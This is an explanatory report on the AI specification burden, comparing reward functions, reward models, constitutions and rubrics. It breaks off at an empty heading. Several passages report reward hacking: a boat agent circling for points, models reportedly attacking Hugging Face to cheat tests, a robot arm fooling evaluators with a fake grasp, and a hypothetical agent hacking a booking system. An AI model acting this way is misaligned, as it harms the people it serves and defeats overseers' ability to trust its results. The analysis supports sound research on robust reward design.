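# Does relocating the specification burden ever reduce it?

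## What is specified, where it is written, and how the burden is measured

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Somebody has to decide what scores well. A line of code can specify this for a board game, but nobody can write down everything they want from a chatbot that answers medical questions or a coding agent that works unattended for a day. Researchers have tried a series of ways to convey what they want: formulas, hints, trained judges, documents of principles, and checklists.

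In this report, the *intended objective* is what the people giving the specification want, whether or not they can state it. An *artifact* is what they write it down or store it in. The *specification burden* is the total human work, expertise and remaining error involved in getting the intended objective into a system, counted over all stages. Advocates of each newer artifact offered it as a way to avoid the trouble with an older one. Switching may have reduced the burden or moved it to someone else, and telling these cases apart requires care about what to count.

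### How training on a reward works

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an *action*, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the *reward*. In chess the state is the board position and the action is a move. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses: for every state, it gives a probability to every available action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *discounted return*,

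G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away adds 7.29 to the return. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats.

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's answer, the policy is the model, and the reward often comes as a single number once the answer is complete.

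The goal of chess is easy to specify. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a designer can give 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to everything else, and this fully specifies what a player wants. Protecting the queen needs no reward of its own because it matters only as a means to winning. In messier domains the number of states may be infinite, and specifying a reward for each would take more time and thought than anyone has, so people write something shorter.

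### Proxies and reward hacking

The shorter thing is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests for working code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a *proxy gap*,

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

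where x is a prompt, y is an answer, r* is the score that would capture what the developers actually want, and r̃ is the score that training uses. They blame the gap on compression. A valid proof and a fabricated one can land on the same score, and then nothing in the training signal favours the valid one.

Plain language doesn't escape this, because people mostly can't say everything they mean. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a "lossy projection" of what the user has in mind, which includes unstated requirements and alternatives the user has already rejected. A better form wouldn't always capture the missing part, because the user may not have it in mind yet. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, observes that people often cannot articulate their full expectations until a counterexample exposes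 an omission.

An imperfect proxy can be harmless for a long time, until training optimizes for it. The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, and assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

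This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the intended objective. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard training or selection pushes for a higher proxy score. A barely trained boat would probably never have found the lagoon trick.

The obvious patch is a bonus for finishing, but the bonus has to be large enough. In an invented example, circling earns one point per step forever, the finish is fifty steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Circling is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while a finishing bonus of 50 is worth 50 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 30, so the boat keeps circling. Whoever sets the bonus has to account for the discount factor, the length of the course and every other source of points in the game.

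Ten years later, the exploits are more serious. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

### The five artifacts

Roughly in order of arrival, they are:

- A reward function is a formula or program that gives a number to each step or outcome. An engineer writes it, and the training code runs it exactly as written.
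- A shaping potential gives each state a value, and the training code adds the (discounted) differences in value to the reward as hints for learning. Engineers usually write it too, though *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) enlists a model that handles images and text. The standard guarantee, that hints of this form leave the best policies unchanged, dates from 1999.
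- A reward model is a trained network that predicts which behaviour people would prefer and supplies the reward. Nobody writes it. Annotators compare pairs of behaviours, the network learns to predict their choices, and the training code uses its output as the score. Van Roy credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the approach.
- A constitution is a document in ordinary language stating how a model should behave and why; a developer's "model spec" is one. The developer's staff write it. In the method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model reads the principles and judges behaviour against them.
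- A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. A subject expert or another model writes it, and a *grader*, which may be a person but is usually a model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Rubrics have no clean starting date, since examiners have always had them. Their wide use as training rewards for language models came after the first constitutions.

The newer artifacts tend to build on the older ones. For example, AI feedback based on a constitution still has to be converted into a number before reinforcement learning can use it. Wang and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same as with human feedback, except that AI judges replace the annotators.

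Artifacts further down the list need more interpretation. A computer can execute a formula, but a reader has to interpret a sentence about honesty. The Qwen Team saw the same shift in its rewards for coding agents, which range from automatic tests to rubrics to AI evaluators that inspect a whole codebase. Each step came closer to what users want and relied more on open-ended judgement.

### Three measures of the burden

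The most visible measure is the expertise and hours that people put in. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe the usual way to fix a hand-written reward, which is to train an agent, look at what it does, edit the reward and train again. They conjecture that this is slow and ad hoc, and that it takes knowledge of reinforcement learning that many domain experts lack. Comparing two behaviours takes no such knowledge, but large sets of comparisons are expensive to collect. Counting only hours would therefore be misleading, because a specialist's hour requires expertise that an annotator's does not.

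The next measure is the error rate before optimisation, meaning how often the artifact gives the wrong verdict on ordinary behaviour. A test suite makes such an error when it passes a wrong program or fails a right one. For a numerical reward, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. It defines a proxy as *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In the paper's traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true objective is a low total commute time and the proxy is average speed. The two are well correlated among ordinary drivers.

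The remaining measure is exploitability under optimisation, or how badly a policy does on the intended objective once training pushes the proxy up. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking when it optimises a correlated proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. In traffic, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, maximising average speed could lead the cars to block motorway on-ramps. The formula is unchanged, but the behaviour is outside the range the designer had in mind. *Regret* instead measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable result on the intended objective.

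A proxy's error rate is different from its exploitability, though people often confuse the two. A proxy can agree with its designers on nearly everything they have seen and still fail badly when a model is optimised against it. But the two are related. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training penalises drift from the base policy, and the more strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, the weaker the penalty can be.

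Zero exploitability is too strict a requirement, so for practical purposes exploitability is a matter of degree. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), this can hold only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the set of policies is finite, but a large neural network is not restricted to a short list of policies.

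The Qwen Team uses three similar criteria to judge rewards: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. It says most existing methods meet two of them. Automatic tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Language-model judges scale well and cover more, but a model can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert review has good coverage and is hard to game, but it cannot scale. If that is right, a gain on one criterion is a reason to check the other two.

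### The accounting rule

Moving the specification burden from one artifact to another reduces it only if the total across all stages falls while the result matches the intended objective just as closely. The stages include writing, data collection, grading, checking and repair.

The fidelity clause prevents a specification from counting as less of a burden just because it captures less of what is wanted. A reward that gives every outcome the same number takes seconds to write and cannot be hacked under the definition that Skalse and colleagues use, but it is useless. Less extreme cases are fairly common. For example, a checklist that covers only what is easy to check will seem like less work than one that tries to cover everything.

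Hours, error rates and exploitability have no common unit, so they can't be added up. A fair comparison has to hold something constant, for instance by asking which artifact reaches the same regret with fewer hours of the same kind of labour. It also has to account for reuse. A constitution that takes a year to write may require little work per conversation if it governs a billion of them, whereas the work of writing a rubric for a single question serves only that question.

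Four outcomes are possible. The total burden may fall, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide decent small-scale evidence for this. Their method trains a policy on a person's flawed reward function, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and uses them to learn a correction to the reward function. On benchmarks that highlight reward hacking, it performed well with substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. However, a formula generated the preferences, so the experiments didn't test the effects of human fatigue or confusion, and somebody has to supply the reference policy.

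The total burden may also stay the same and pass to someone else. Designers can forbid bad behaviour with constraints instead of penalising it in the reward, but according to Laidlaw and colleagues this "simply shifts the difficulty" to choosing the constraints and weights. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that replacing human annotators with AI judges scales better but lets the policy exploit the judge's blind spots. Both groups make these points in passing, and neither measured the total burden before and after the change.

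Relocating the burden may also increase the total or make it harder to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what looks like both. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company later audited, this reward also favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit spread to answers without the personality. Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, and found the cause only after GPT-5.4. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so they had to add an instruction to the company's coding tool to suppress the goblins. OpenAI also retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data. Counting only the hours spent writing the style reward would leave out all of this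 later work.

Unlike the other three outcomes, becoming harder to see concerns what people know about the total, and it can accompany any of them. It is also the outcome most easily mistaken for a fall in the total.

### Three views

There are broadly three views on whether relocating the specification burden reduces it. The first is that the burden only moves, because the intended objective is complex and that complexity has to enter the system somewhere. The second is that judging behaviour is easier than describing it, so collecting judgments instead of descriptions saves work. The third is that a trained model already represents most of what people mean, so an artifact only has to point to that representation.

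The sources disagree on whether the total burden has a minimum that no choice of artifact can lower. They also disagree on whether judging stays easy and accurate once a capable model trains against the verdicts. The Qwen Team thinks that for coding agents, checking work is already becoming harder than producing it. Finally, the sources disagree on whether developers can rely on what a model has absorbed from human text, or must do the work again by checking that the model acts on it.

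## The view that the burden only moves

If the complexity of the intended objective has to enter the system somewhere, developers who leave it out of the reward function have to supply it later through preference labels, a grader's judgement calls or repairs. The arguments for this view span decades, and some are about programming rather than AI. They don't all support the same conclusion.

### What a short wish leaves out

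The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a small time machine to reset time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother inside. The pump can't interpret English, so he uses a photograph to pick out her body and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

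A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, so it doesn't occur to the owner to rule it out. He also wants his mother to escape without burns or trauma, and he would rather the family dog survived, though not if saving it meant she died. He leaves all of this out of the wish. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The underlying claim is about *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A million digits alternating between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce it. Yudkowsky holds that a program reproducing all of a person's judgements about outcomes would be finite but long.

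Changing the language of the description doesn't seem to remove the specification burden. Anyone can run a program on a machine built for another language by adding a translator, so the length of the shortest description changes by at most the length of the translator. This is probably the best reason to think that no artifact removes the burden, since code, prose and preference labels are all descriptions.

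The number of possible futures doesn't settle whether human wants are really that complex, since in the chess example a simple rule covers more positions than anyone could list. Yudkowsky argues from examples, such as whether to trade a convicted murderer's life for the mother's, and what to do if she has a terminal illness anyway. These examples make it hard to believe in a short formula, but they don't measure how complex those wants are. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, come closer to a number. They treat a formal specification as a program that checks whether other programs satisfy it, and report a conjecture that for many tasks no such checker exists in under a million lines of code. They note that the EU's AI Act runs to 144 pages and is nowhere near formal.

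In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the story as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values. The argument is about how much has to go into a system's goals, not about what the system can predict.

### Counting the bits

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn the complexity argument into a theorem. A designer sends an agent some information about the true reward r\*. The agent builds a proxy r̂ from it and then picks whatever policy maximises r̂ in an environment it knows thoroughly. The proxy may come from code, human comparisons or a constitution, so the result doesn't depend on the artifact. The quantity of interest is the *mutual information* I(r\*; r̂), the number of bits about r\* that the proxy contains. A designer's message of fixed length has to be at least that long. For average true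 reward to stay above a safety threshold V, the authors prove that

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. D measures how much V exceeds the result of optimising a reward function that contains no information about r\*. Roughly, D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list, because most of them will be unattainable.

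For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Those figures depend heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimising an uninformed reward gives about 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is the length of a novel and something a company could write. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are extremely rare among all possible records.

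They may be that rare, since most random strings of logs are gibberish. But the theorem also assumes that the agent can learn nothing about one outcome's reward from another's. An agent that had learned to avoid a blackout on Monday would have to learn separately to avoid one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and the agent generalises perfectly within each group. They argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a group become unattainable together, because having many outcomes in a group is no use when the agent can't reach any of them. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

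The theorem also assumes a very capable agent and a reward fixed in advance. The authors show that with weaker optimisation pressure, even a tiny amount of information can be enough for a proxy that improves on doing nothing useful. They add that updating the reward during use would reduce the burden up front, because the agent can learn what people want from the designer's feedback, from answers to its questions, and from its surroundings. Feedback and answers still take human effort, only later, but learning from the surroundings may not.

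### An interface can add work

Long before chatbots, some programmers hoped that machines would take instructions in ordinary language and so do more of the work. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this was a mistake. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, he argued that communicating across the interface is also work, so changing the interface can increase the work for both people and machines rather than just divide a fixed amount differently.

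Dijkstra argued that a formal notation has a few simple rules, and that following them excludes a lot of nonsense before anyone acts on it. Ordinary language makes it easy to write statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious", so the writer saves effort but somebody has to find the errors later. As evidence, he pointed to Greek mathematics, which he said got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and to the progress that came with the symbols of Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole.

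This warning goes further than the view that the burden only moves. On that view, switching from code to prose would leave the total unchanged, but Dijkstra thought the total could rise drastically. If it can rise, it can presumably also fall, and Dijkstra himself gives an example of it falling. High-level programming languages turned many silly mistakes into error messages, where machine code would have produced wrong answers.

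In his note, Dijkstra expected natural-language programming to fail, but people now direct coding agents in plain English. His point about checking has held up better. A compiler rejects a malformed program, but a language model usually does something plausible with a vague request, and the person who made the request has to notice if it was the wrong thing.

### What unhackability requires

Complexity would matter less if designers could leave things out of a reward without ever being misled by it. Skalse and colleagues studied when this is possible. An unhackable proxy may leave out distinctions between policies, as long as it never reverses one.

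Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values all three equally. A reward for the attic and the bedroom alone is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's ranking. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic then outscores cleaning the other two rooms. Whether a reward can treat unequal rooms as equal also depends on their exact values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each equally is unhackable. If the last is worth 3 instead, equal rewards are hackable, because they still favor cleaning the other two rooms even though the last is now worth more than both together.

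Each of these robots either always cleans a given room or never does. If whether they clean a room can be random, the safe simplification fails too. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, half the time, and another cleans the attic 40 percent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first robot scores higher under the attic-and-bedroom reward (0.5 to 0.4), but the owner values the second more (1.4 to 0.5).

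The main theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It applies to every set of policies that contains an *open* subset, meaning some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable on such a set, then at least one of them gives every policy the same return, or the two rank all the policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) This holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. So if two reward functions rank policies differently, and small changes are possible in every direction, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

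Restricting attention to policies within a fixed margin of the best return doesn't help, nor does restricting it to nearly deterministic ones, because both sets include an open subset. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem's exception for finite lists of policies by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted) must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and a proxy can then only match the true ranking, reverse it or tie the two, which leaves no room for a useful simplification.

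So a designer generally can't write a simpler reward and have a guarantee that raising it never lowers the true reward. A simpler proxy may still be good enough. A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever go near them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" partly for this reason, and they stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

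Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison with a base policy is a less strict test, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out. The difference matters in practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a model with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies whose largest errors are the same size. The first proxy overrates outputs that are rare to begin with, and the second overrates the most common one. Before any optimisation, the true reward is 0.31. Optimising the first proxy raises it to about 0.67, and optimising harder lowers it to 0.40, which is still above the starting value. Selecting the top-scoring output from ever larger samples eventually lowers it to 0.10. Optimising the second proxy lowers the true reward from the outset. Both proxies are hackable, but the first is still useful to a developer who can stop in time.

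Designers can also plan for a proxy's errors without describing them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward that correlates with the proxy to a given degree. This improved worst-case results across five test environments. Designers still have to choose the degree of correlation, but that is far less work than listing everything the proxy omits.

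### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, makes the broadest claim. It argues from three philosophical premises that reward functions, learned preferences and constitutions share one limit because each turns values into a fixed object for a system to optimise towards.

David Hume's *is-ought gap* is the principle that no set of facts entails a conclusion about what ought to be. When an annotator picks answer A over answer B, the choice may express a moral conviction, a whim or a misreading, and the recorded data look the same. This is a serious problem if a system is meant to learn what is right, but less serious if it is meant to learn what the specifiers want. Inferring what they want is still hard, though asking them further questions can sometimes solve the problem.

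Another is *value pluralism*, which Spizzirri takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. It holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no set of weights for combining them is correct. Developers can keep several objectives separate, but the system still has to act, and any choice it makes implies a weighting. If Berlin is right, "the best achievable result" is sometimes undefined, and so is regret. But people live with plural values too, and someone can want a system to handle conflicts as well as a thoughtful person would without asking for correct weights.

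The last premise is the *extended frame problem*. A capable system changes the world, and the words people used to specify its values can stop fitting the new circumstances. In Spizzirri's example, developers who want transparency train a system to give clear explanations, and it becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect its actual processing. "Transparency" could then mean either clarity or accuracy, which nobody had needed to distinguish before. This seems right, but it shows that specifications need maintenance, not that specification is impossible.

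Spizzirri acknowledges that each difficulty has partial workarounds but argues that these workarounds undermine one another. More data on choices might narrow the is-ought gap, but under pluralism the data record conflicts that have no stable resolution. Separate objectives respect pluralism, but their meanings drift. New data could track the drift, but people express their new choices in the old vocabulary. A specification falls into the trap when it stops updating from the process it governs, and periodic retraining only replaces one snapshot with a newer one.

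Spizzirri says explicitly that the argument doesn't show that specification is useless, that values can't be represented formally, or that developers should abandon preference training and constitutions. Fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. The argument also doesn't rule out a fixed method that nobody has thought of yet.

The trap is therefore a claim about how faithful a fixed specification can stay, and it doesn't imply that the total work stays constant. The proposed remedy does look like relocation, though. Spizzirri wants "open" specifications, which a system keeps revising as it interacts with people. This replaces a large writing job with endless supervision, and Spizzirri concedes that such a system is at least as hard to verify as a fixed one.

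### Information and labour

The main objection to the view is that a fixed amount of information doesn't imply a fixed amount of human work, because the receiver may already have some of the information. "Make a béchamel" is a complete instruction for a trained cook but useless to a small child, though the sauce is equally complicated in both cases. The cook's training took years, but whoever writes the menu doesn't have to repeat it.

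Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay, where he writes that a genie with all of your criteria for judgement would need only the wish that it do what you should wish for. The complexity is then in the genie. The argument about translators also allows for it, because even an enormous translator doesn't have to be written if it already exists. Theorists call the length of what remains to be said, given what the receiver already has, *conditional complexity*. People disagree about how far language models have reduced it.

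In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into *essential* ones, which belong to the problem itself, and *accidental* ones, which come from the tools of the day. By most observers' estimates, high-level languages made programmers at least five times as productive. They did so by removing complexity "that was never inherent in the program at all", so nobody had to do that work somewhere else. But such savings are limited. If accidental difficulties take up half the effort, eliminating all of them only doubles productivity.

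For Brooks, the essential part is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He thought clients usually don't know what they want, and that nobody can fully specify a modern program before building and trying some versions of it. The view that the burden only moves is most convincing here, because a better artifact can spare people from encoding a decision but not from making it.

Yet even essential work can cost less per use. Brooks recommended buying software instead of building it, because n users who share a program effectively multiply its developers' productivity by n. The program is as complex as before, but each buyer pays for only a fraction of it. He observed that this had become possible because companies adapted to the software. In the 1960s, they thought their payroll rules too specialised for a standard package, but by the 1980s they were buying packages and changing their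 payroll procedures to fit. Some of the saving came from accepting something other than what they had originally wanted, and that part doesn't count as a lighter burden.

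## The view that judging behaviour is easier than describing it

Brooks thought clients couldn't specify a program until they had tried some versions of it. If he was right, it may be better to show people some behaviour and ask what they think of it than to ask them to describe what they want up front. People can often tell a good result from a bad one without being able to say what makes it good. Advocates of learning from judgements conclude that replacing formulas with judgements lowers the specification burden, because judgements take less time and expertise than formulas and follow the intended objective more closely.

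In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Demonstration fails, for example, when a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. They also wanted non-experts to be able to teach the system without spending much time.

### The backflip

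The most famous example in OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. OpenAI's researchers also wrote a reward function by hand, which took two hours and produced a flip that was "a lot less elegant".

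The hand-written function is short:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

So the objective wasn't complex in Yudkowsky's sense. Most of the two hours presumably went on finding quantities and weights that produce a flip, and judging clips spared the researchers that search. In Brooks's terms, they avoided an accidental difficulty. The backflip is therefore weak evidence about objectives that really are complex, such as giving good medical advice.

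The researchers answered the backflip queries themselves, so both figures in the comparison of hours are for expert time. That makes the comparison fairer, but it covers only one behaviour, and the people who judged the elegance had built the method.

Better evidence about non-experts comes from the contractors who judged clips for the paper's other experiments. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the contractors' judgements worked better than the game's own score because the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking a car.

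### From choices to a reward

A choice between two clips isn't a number, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. Christiano and colleagues converted one into the other with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system used in chess. A network predicts a reward for every step of a clip. If R_A and R_B are the sums of those predictions over clips A and B, the model assumes that a person picks A with probability

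P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the sums. If the sums are equal, it is 50 percent. A gap of 1 in A's favour makes it 73 percent, and a gap of 3 makes it 95 percent.

The network's first predictions are close to arbitrary. Each time a person chooses between two clips, the training code computes a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to that choice. If the network gave clip A a 73 percent chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B. The code then adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the answers so far, which tends to raise the predicted reward of whatever the preferred clips have in common. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the code discards pairs that the person can't compare.

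Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. As the policy's behaviour changes, the system draws new pairs of clips from it for the person to compare. To make good use of the person's time, the system trains several copies of the reward-predicting network and selects the pairs on which their predictions differ most, although on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

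The method saves human effort because the network generalises. Once trained, it can score any number of steps that nobody has watched, so people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

The formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. This keeps the predicted probability of any choice from exceeding 95 percent and limits how much a single mistake can distort the reward.

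### Work outside the hour

The method needs more than the hour of judging. The robot also needed about 70 hours of simulated experience, though the simulator ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would have to run for all 70 hours, probably with somebody nearby to pick it up. Training on a hand-written reward takes simulation too, so a fair comparison counts only the difference. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and five hours of judging cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

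Neither figure includes the expert work of building the system. But experts only had to do that work once, and the same method then worked for both robots and video games. Brooks saw the same kind of saving in software shared by many buyers.

People also still wrote descriptions for the judges. Contractors judging Hopper's ordinary task, moving right, were told in writing that the robot's central joint should move right and that its height should break ties. Those judging Atari games had to play the game for five minutes, then follow a short guide to good and bad play. Such instructions are specifications, though they can be very short because a human reader fills in the rest.

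Some of the contractors' instructions also contained expert hints. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors' answers trained a better policy than simulated answers that followed the true reward exactly. The researchers think this happened because they had told the contractors to prefer robots that were standing upright. Part of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote that instruction.

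Finally, people can't do all the judging in advance and have to continue while the policy trains. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on forever. The effect of optimisation on a learned reward is a larger problem than this one.

### When the judge can't see

The main objection to relying on judgement comes from the same project. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot meant to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp from the camera's position, so the evaluators approved it.

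The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This is a fair reply to the objection, since the evaluators knew what a grasp was and only lacked a clear view of it. Drawing the lines presumably took little effort, but first somebody had to notice that the robot wasn't grasping anything and work out why the evaluators thought it was. That person needed better information than the evaluators had. The lines also help only with depth, so a different blind spot would need its own diagnosis and fix.

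Other blind spots would be far harder to remove. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk by Google DeepMind researcher Dragan (2024), gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. To judge the system's behaviour correctly, the user would need a record of what it did, enough knowledge to recognise the hack, and time to check the record. If every booking needs such a check, judging behaviour may no longer be easier than describing it.

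A backflip is easy to judge because everything that matters is on the screen. Judging behaviour instead of describing it should therefore save the most effort on tasks whose results are visible and brief, and the least where the important facts are hidden or appear only later.

### Written rewards as evidence

People can also keep writing rewards but have the system take them less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't think to mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

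The method starts from a model of how designers choose rewards:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M)

Here w̃ is the set of weights she wrote down, w\* is the set she would want on reflection, M is the environment she had in mind, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Under this model, designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they are thinking about. Applying Bayes' rule to the written weights then gives a probability for each candidate set of true weights.

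Because M contains no lava, a candidate reward that penalises lava heavily explains the written reward as well as one that ignores lava. The robot therefore remains uncertain how bad lava is. If it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, it takes the longer route around the lava.

In simulation this worked reliably when the robot could identify each type of terrain, and it also worked with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The written reward then applied to the classifier's labels, which aren't a linear function of the sensor readings. The method covers only linear rewards, so it was harder to infer which ones fitted and how much uncertainty to assign to them.

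This protection seems to reduce the burden, because the designer does no extra work for it. However, it requires the robot to know which environment she had in mind, and the true reward has to be close to one of the candidates. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss benefits, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which would bring back some of the human work. They also tested the method without human designers, using flawed rewards they generated themselves.

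*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested a related idea on people. Designers usually tune one reward to work in several environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a common reward that explained them all.

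Participants recruited online set the weights with sliders and could see the resulting behaviour. Thirty people designed rewards for five small grid worlds, and 60 did so for a robot arm moving around a person and a vase. Everybody tried both designing the rewards separately and tuning a single reward jointly. On average, designing them separately took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Regret stayed lower even when the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the jointly tuned reward, so the gain didn't come from the inference alone.

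This is some of the best evidence that relocating the burden can reduce it, because the same people spent less time and got a better result. But in a follow-up with 80 people and sets of three, seven or nine environments, regret was still lower while the difference in time was no longer significant. With three environments there is little to keep track of at once, and with nine the time spent on the separate jobs adds up.

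The researchers also showed participants the target behaviour and asked them to reproduce it, so the study measured how hard it is to encode a decision somebody else has already made. Participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, which Brooks considered the hard part.

### Recent user studies

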